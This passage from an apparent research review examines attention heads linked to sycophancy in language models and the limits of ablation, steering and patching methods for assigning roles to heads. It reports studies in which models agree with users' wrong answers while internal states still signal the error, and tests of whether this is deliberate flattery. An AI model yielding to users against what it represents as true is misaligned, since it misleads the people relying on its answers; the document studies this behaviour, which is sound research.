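The effect in Llama is substantial, but the one in Gemma may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the set was that size, Gemma abandoned 31 of 90 correct answers with steering and 35 of 86 without it. Its accuracy after the objection rose more clearly, from 42.6% to 53.6%. On the same assumption, though, more than half of that gain came from questions Gemma had first answered wrongly, so steering did more than help it keep its correct answers.

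To see what these heads respond to, the researchers compared the 32 Gemma heads whose classifiers were most accurate with the 32 whose classifiers were least accurate. They measured attention from the model's concession (such as "My apologies") and from its second answer. The first group attended mostly to the user's disagreement and to the concession, while the second group spread its attention more evenly over the conversation.

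The disagreement and the concession are also the most recent parts of the conversation, so a head that attends mostly to nearby text would show the same pattern. The steering experiment can't rule this out, because it changes what the heads write rather than where they attend. Genadi and colleagues describe the attention patterns as correlational.

### Do agreement and lying share heads?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the stronger claim that models detect the user's error and still agree. The study tests twelve open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the sycophancy task, the user states a correct or incorrect answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the second task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. In the third, the prompt tells the model to lie.

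Pandey ranks heads by how much their average output at the last token differs between the two conditions of a task:

$$w_h = \lVert W_O^h(\bar{v}_h^{+} - \bar{v}_h^{-}) \rVert$$

Here $\bar{v}_h^{+}$ and $\bar{v}_h^{-}$ are the head's average outputs in the two conditions, before the matrix $W_O^h$ maps them into the hidden state. For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compares the top $\sqrt{N}$ heads for each task, so that chance alone would produce an overlap of about one head. Sycophancy and true-or-false judgments shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads across the twelve models, with a median of 67%. Seven models also took the instructed-lying test:

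| Model | Top heads compared | Sycophancy and true-or-false judgments | Sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

The overlap with instructed lying ranges from 25% to 74%, usually well below the overlap with true-or-false judgments. Across all heads, the rankings for sycophancy and instructed lying correlate at 0.73 to 0.93.

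Path patching of individual connections between heads gave even higher correlations. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between sycophancy and true-or-false judgments. Across all three tasks, the correlations were between 0.973 and 0.996 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.988 and 0.995 in Phi-4. A few strong connections can dominate these correlations, so a high value doesn't show that every connection has the same effect in each task.

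The ranking measures how much a head's output changes, not how much the head affects the answer. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching instead, sycophancy and true-or-false judgments shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Pandey uses "lying" for an internal signal that separates true from false statements, although nobody lies in the true-or-false task. The sycophancy task similarly compares incorrect opinions with correct ones, rather than sycophantic answers with honest ones. Both tasks require the model to assess a claim, so it isn't surprising that they involve many of the same heads.

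Switching off the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge. Switching off the shared heads in Qwen3-8B had the opposite effect, lowering sycophancy by 61 percentage points, so the same kind of head can make agreement less likely in one model and more likely in another. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads with averages had no clear effect, though other interventions on the same heads did.

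Most of the heads also remain after training that makes a model less sycophantic. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with incorrect opinions 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B, yet the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey takes this to mean that the training suppressed the behaviour and left the underlying signal in place. If the signal represents whether a claim is false, this is desirable, because a model needs the signal to disagree.

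### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found much weaker effects for individual heads. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has doubts about her treatment. The model played either a neutral person or one who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Most situations have no factual answer to check.

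The hidden states for the three modes were perfectly separable from layer 14 on, although a language model that read only the responses often confused the modes. Each mode had its own role description in the prompt, which may explain some of the separation. As a check, the researchers wrote 60 situations that suggested a mode without describing a role, and a classifier still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But some of those situations involve a hostile person and others a chance of promotion, so the classifier may have detected the type of situation rather than the mode.

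The researchers then zeroed the outputs of all 96 heads in six of the model's 42 layers, one head at a time. Zeroing any one of 26 heads disrupted the warmth mode at least 1.5 times as much as the other two modes. No head was similarly specific to either of those modes. In the warmth mode, zeroing ten of the most important heads together had 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer, compared with 1.6% and 1.7% in the other two.

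The study also found that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its role. Removing the head whose attention changed most across the three modes had almost no effect on the output. Another head was highly specific to sycophancy, but none of the study's attention measures identified it.

### One model, three results

All three studies tested Gemma-2-9B-it, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement there.

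| Study | Task | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answer a question after the user names a wrong option | Share of sycophantic answers after replacing ten heads' outputs | 100% → 23.0% |
| Pandey | Assess a correct or incorrect claim | Top heads shared by sycophancy and true-or-false judgments | 16 of 26 |
| Jain and colleagues | Play an agreeable person | Effect of zeroing ten heads, relative to zeroing a layer | 1.6% to 4.4% |

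Much of the gap between the first and last rows may come from the measures. Jain and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$) an intervention:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Ten heads produced a divergence of about 0.07 in the warmth mode. In a choice between two answers, a shift from 59% and 41% to 41% and 59% has a divergence of only 0.066, so an effect of this size could flip a close decision. The effect is tiny compared with the damage from zeroing a layer, but zeroing a layer removes far more than sycophancy. Chen and colleagues count flipped answers, and they chose questions on which the user's opinion had already determined the answer.

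The tasks also differ. A few heads can carry a named option from the user's sentence to the last position. A role description affects the wording and tone of a whole response, and the first token may reveal little of that. Jain and colleagues also skipped 36 of the 42 layers, so they may have missed important heads.

When Jain and colleagues zeroed six important heads together in the warmth mode, the effect was only 18% of the sum of their separate effects, so the heads seem to compensate for one another. When they zeroed the full set of ten heads, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. A small effect from zeroing a few heads is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on such heads.

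Pandey's heads are probably not the opinion heads. The user states an opinion in both conditions of Pandey's task, so the effect of a head that only registers which answer the user named would largely cancel out when the outputs are averaged. The ranking favours heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. In Gemma-2-2B, those heads reduce agreement while opinion heads increase it, much like the resisting and driving heads in models that process pictures. The false-premise heads in Llama-2 come from another kind of prompt, so using one label for all these heads, such as "sycophancy head", would require transfer tests.

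Genadi and colleagues found that only about a third of their top heads were also among the top heads for truthfulness, and that the directions for the two behaviours were slightly opposed on average. Pandey, whose findings conflict with these, attributes the earlier result to differences in prompt format. The conflict may also arise because the studies made different comparisons. Genadi and colleagues sorted conversations by whether the model gave in, whereas Pandey sorted prompts by whether the user was right.

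### Does the model know the user is wrong?

A model that agrees with a user's wrong opinion can often answer the same question correctly without pressure from the user. Chen and colleagues, like Genadi and colleagues, require this before they count a wrong answer as sycophantic, but Pandey reports no such check. It is harder to tell whether the model still represents the correct answer, or at least the user's error, while it agrees.

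Pandey's evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy rate was only 28%, so it presumably disagreed with most of the incorrect opinions. The average signal that a claim is wrong may come mainly from those cases. Qwen3-8B is a better test, since it agreed with every incorrect opinion. A classifier trained on its hidden states in the sycophancy task still separated true from false statements in the other task, with an AUROC of 0.85. The hidden states therefore contained information about truth that the model's answers didn't reflect. But Qwen3-8B also scored 50% on the true-or-false questions, which is about chance, so it may have had trouble using this information even without a stated opinion.

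Using the logit lens, Pandey also found that sycophantic and honest responses differed most in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and less at the end. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct judgment. But if both kinds of response began with a correct judgment and only the sycophantic ones lost it, the difference should grow toward the end. The difference does grow in Llama-3.1-70B, but Pandey finds no separate override in that model.

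Chen and colleagues saw no sign at the last position that Llama first favored the correct letter and then dropped it. The probability of each of the four letters stayed near 25% until the user's letter rose. The logit lens may have missed an early preference for the correct letter, or that preference may have been present at other positions. When a user only expresses doubt, some heads encode the correct answer as the model abandons it, but the model has just written that answer, so the heads could be getting it from the conversation.

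The model may also treat the user's opinion as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions they had answered correctly. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source than when it came from the user. When a source and the user supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often if the prompt presented it as more trustworthy.

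The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer and that only accuracy counted. A model that still had the correct answer and agreed only to please the user should then have given the correct one. But the user's opinion had about the same effect as when the user could see the reply. This is evidence against deliberate flattery, though a habit learned in training could persist regardless of who sees the answer.

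The models that followed users less also tended to follow reliable sources less. In a test where half of the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from reliable sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. In open models, Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted corrections from reliable sources less often.

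## Tests of whether a head has the role assigned to it

Memory heads, opinion heads and false-premise heads got their names from similar experiments. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines how much such experiments can establish. Researchers usually assign a role to a head when removing it harms a behaviour, a simple classifier can read the relevant information from its output, and restoring the original output repairs the harm. Quirke adds a harder test. If a head's output specifies addition, copying that output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

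### Moving a head's output into another prompt

Quirke tested chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), the order of dates, and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Quirke set the output of one head at a time to zero at every position, and chose as candidates the heads whose removal harmed one task much more than any other. The five best heads were cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task.

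Classifiers that used these heads' outputs told the tasks apart with 76% to 93% accuracy. But classifiers that used randomly chosen heads from the same layers did at least as well, so this is hardly evidence that the selected heads in particular have the role assigned to them.

The repair test shows at which stage a head matters. For the top arithmetic head in Qwen, restoring the head's output while the model was answering repaired all of the damage, but restoring it in the prompt repaired 2%. This head seems to support the answer rather than choose the operation. By a stricter measure, it isn't specific to arithmetic, because removing it spoiled 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% of the answers on another task.

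The results for clock times in Qwen looked more promising. Removing the five selected heads made the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely on this task, and at most 1.6 times less likely on any other task. For the leading head, restoring its output at prompt positions reversed 82% of the damage.

Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt that adds hours to a time into one that subtracts them. This made the answer to the addition prompt 3.4 times as likely (a rise of 1.209 in log probability). In a control, both prompts asked for the same operation. Copying the output made the source prompt's answer 3.8 times as likely (a rise of 1.338), even though there was no change of operation to transfer. The head evidently carries general information about its prompt. It is in the first layer, so it can pass on words such as "after" but has no results from earlier layers to use.

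The other heads with this pattern did no better. The table shows how much the copied output raised the log probability of the other prompt's answer.

| Model and task | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Effect of copying the output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison, head in layer 8 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison, head in layer 6 | 104% | −0.015 |
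| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 95% | +0.126 |

In the last row, the other prompt's answer gained 0.236 on the correct one, but it gained 0.279 in a control that used the same kind of comparison. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence of what a head's output contains. The dispute over causal tracing and editing arose from a similar problem, because restoring an answer does not necessarily show where the model stores it.

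These negative results have limits. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task, and reports no confidence intervals for the individual heads. The method might also miss a transferable signal. To check this, Quirke added to Qwen's hidden state a vector known to represent a comparison task. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The head experiments also had to override an explicit request, which is the harder case.

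A head can also fail the test even though it has a real role. For example, an opinion head would fail if it only marked which option the user named. Failure counts against the claim that a head performs a reusable operation, but not against every claim about what the head does.

### Compensation by other components

The first ground, harm after removal, is also hard to interpret. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts and removed its attention sublayers one at a time, replacing each sublayer's output with its output from other prompts. They compared the resulting fall in the answer's logit with the sublayer's direct contribution to that logit.

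Removing a sublayer should lower the answer's logit by at least the sublayer's direct contribution, since later layers also lose information they might use. McGrath and colleagues found that the logit usually fell by less, which they called the Hydra effect. In the middle layers, changes in later components restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a sublayer that added 1.0 would appear to add only 0.3. Some later attention sublayers promoted the answer more strongly, and late MLPs, which often suppress the leading answer, suppressed it less.

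In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to choose between Mary and John. Three heads are mainly responsible for copying the correct name. Removing all three only lowers the correct name's logit lead from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well causes 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

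A search that removes one head at a time from an intact model can easily miss backup heads. Gong and colleagues instead looked for heads whose removal matters more once the main heads are gone. Their method identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

Some compensation comes from simple rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final hidden state by a factor $S$ that depends on its size. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in the answer's logit, when no later component reacts, as

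$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where $S'$ is the factor after the removal and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the compensation. The total varied so much between individual tokens that they doubted a single explanation would be found.

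Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. In their account, the compensating components don't switch on after a removal but were already pushing against the removed signal. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

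$$E_r(\lambda) = b_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

For example, a component with $b_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ normally contributes −0.3, which works against the correct answer. When the signal is removed, it contributes 0.2, and a researcher who saw only the second value might call it a backup. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

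Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far below the earlier estimate. But they studied one task at one token position, and chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Their account fits those components well but may not apply to other components.

Compensation by other components makes a small effect hard to interpret, because the head may matter a great deal in the intact model. Large effects are also harder to interpret, because the modified model's behaviour partly reflects how those components respond to the change.

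### Zero or an average

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that setting a head's output to zero removes both its average output and the current prompt's deviation from that average. Replacing the output with the average removes only the deviation. If one number in a head's output averages 5 but is 5.2 on the current prompt, zeroing changes it by 5.2, while replacing it with the average changes it by 0.2. Later layers have learned to work with values near 5, and they may never have received a zero in training.

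Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. For each attention head and MLP sublayer in GPT-2 small, they searched for the constant output that did the least damage on the Mary-and-John task. Zero, the average and this optimum are all constants, so none of them contains information about the current prompt. Any damage beyond what the optimum causes must therefore come from the inserted value rather than from the lost information.

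For the median component, using the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as using zero and 33.0% as much as using the average. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing was a side effect, as was about two thirds of the damage from using the average.

Replacing a head's output with an average carries a different risk, because the average preserves anything the head does on every prompt in the set. Suppose a head pushes the model to go along with the question, and does so equally strongly whatever year the question states. If researchers replace its output with the average over false-premise questions, the push remains and the head looks unimportant. The choice of prompts for the average therefore matters as much as the choice between zero and an average.

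Zeroing can make a helpful head look harmful. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found a head in the last attention layer that promoted the correct token, yet removing it sometimes raised that token's logit, which only rescaling could have caused. Rescaling alone can't explain why switching off false-premise heads changed the models' answers, because it leaves the ranking of the tokens essentially unchanged. But many of those heads are in early layers, where the unusual values produced by zeroing could have had other effects. The original study did not compare zeroing with using average outputs instead.

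### Signals spread over many heads

A ranking of heads always has a top, even if the heads below it would do just as well. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, built a detector that shows this. For each head, it measures how far the attention weights $P$ over $T$ positions are from uniform:

$$D = \log T - H(P)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy. With eight positions, $D$ is 0 if the head attends equally to all of them and about 2.08 if it attends to only one. The detector averages $D$ over the answer's tokens, and a classifier combines the averages from all heads to predict whether the answer is correct.

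For Llama-3.2-3B on trivia questions, the detector had an AUROC of 0.858. Van Dijk then dropped the heads with the largest weights in the classifier:

| Heads dropped | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.858 |
| Top 5 | 0.857 |
| Top 10 | 0.853 |
| Top 20 | 0.862 |
| Top 50 | 0.872 |

The small rise at the end probably means little, since the paper's main results give 0.835 for the same model and dataset. But the detector clearly performed no worse without its 50 most influential heads, so many heads must carry overlapping information, and the classifier needs only some of them. The selected heads also varied, and none appeared on all four datasets that van Dijk tested.

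Van Dijk removed these heads from the classifier's inputs but not from the model. The result shows that a high rank in a classifier is weak evidence that a head has a special role, which matters for studies that use classifiers to choose which heads to steer. It doesn't show that the model could answer equally well without these heads.

### Why a large attention weight can have a small effect

Van Dijk's detector uses only attention weights, which show where a head reads from but not what it writes. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the head copies. The direction of that vector matters too. If $\alpha$ is the weight on a token, $v$ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix, and $u$ is a direction of length 1 that favours a particular answer, the head's direct push toward that answer is

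$$\alpha\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(v,u)$$

Suppose two heads attend to the false year in a question about Einstein's prize, and $u$ is the direction that favours "1920":

| | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Cosine with $u$ | Push toward "1920" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

Head B gives the year an eighth as much attention as head A does but pushes almost seven times as hard toward "1920". If its cosine were −0.9, it would push just as hard against "1920", like the heads in GPT-2 that suppress the tokens they attend to. In either case, an attention map would make head A look more important.

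Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested a similar product, but used the direction of the attention sublayer's whole output instead of the direction of a single answer. They ranked tokens in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and removed the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens. This harmed predictions most when the ranking combined weight, length and direction, and least when it used attention weights alone.

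The attention sink at the first token of a prompt is an extreme case. Its value vectors are typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, according to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026). But *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a heavily attended token with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

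Even the full product covers only what a head writes directly, not how later layers use or counteract that output, so researchers still need interventions to test the head's role.

### Controls for a convincing claim

To test a head's role, an intervention first has to remove that head's output. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found code that was meant to zero individual heads but acted after the model had already mixed their outputs together. On a copying task with GPT-2 small, the top five heads from the faulty version and the top five from the corrected version did not overlap.

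Huang then compared the five heads that mattered most with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 random sets from the same layers. On new examples, removing the selected heads lowered the log probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 per head, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the selected one. This comparison is far more informative than the one in the study of false-premise heads, which has a single random result per model.

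But the same five heads also affected arithmetic. When Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying, about 8% of random sets of heads scored at least as high as the selected five. In a larger run, about 27% did. The heads clearly matter, but perhaps not for copying in particular. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the damage to arithmetic, because GPT-2 small already got every sum wrong.

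A control can also use random heads that attend to the relevant words as much as the selected heads do. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used this kind of control for heads that attend to images in Qwen3-VL-8B. Seven of eight selected sets still had larger effects than all 20 random sets of each kind, so a real effect can pass this control.

For false-premise heads, researchers should switch off the same heads at other positions, such as the film's title, as well as at the false year. If that corrects as many answers, the effect has little to do with the false year. They should choose the heads using one set of question templates and test them on another set with different facts. The second set should include errors other than wrong years and some questions with true premises.

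A transfer test could then show what information the heads pass on. Researchers could save the heads' outputs at the year in "Why did Einstein win the physics Nobel in 1920?" and insert them at the year in "Why did Marie Curie win the chemistry Nobel in 1911?", where the premise is true. For comparison, they could insert outputs from a question that correctly dates Niels Bohr's physics prize to 1922. If the heads signal a conflict between the year and the person, only the outputs from the Einstein question should change the answer about Curie. If both sets of outputs change it equally, the heads are probably just passing on the year.
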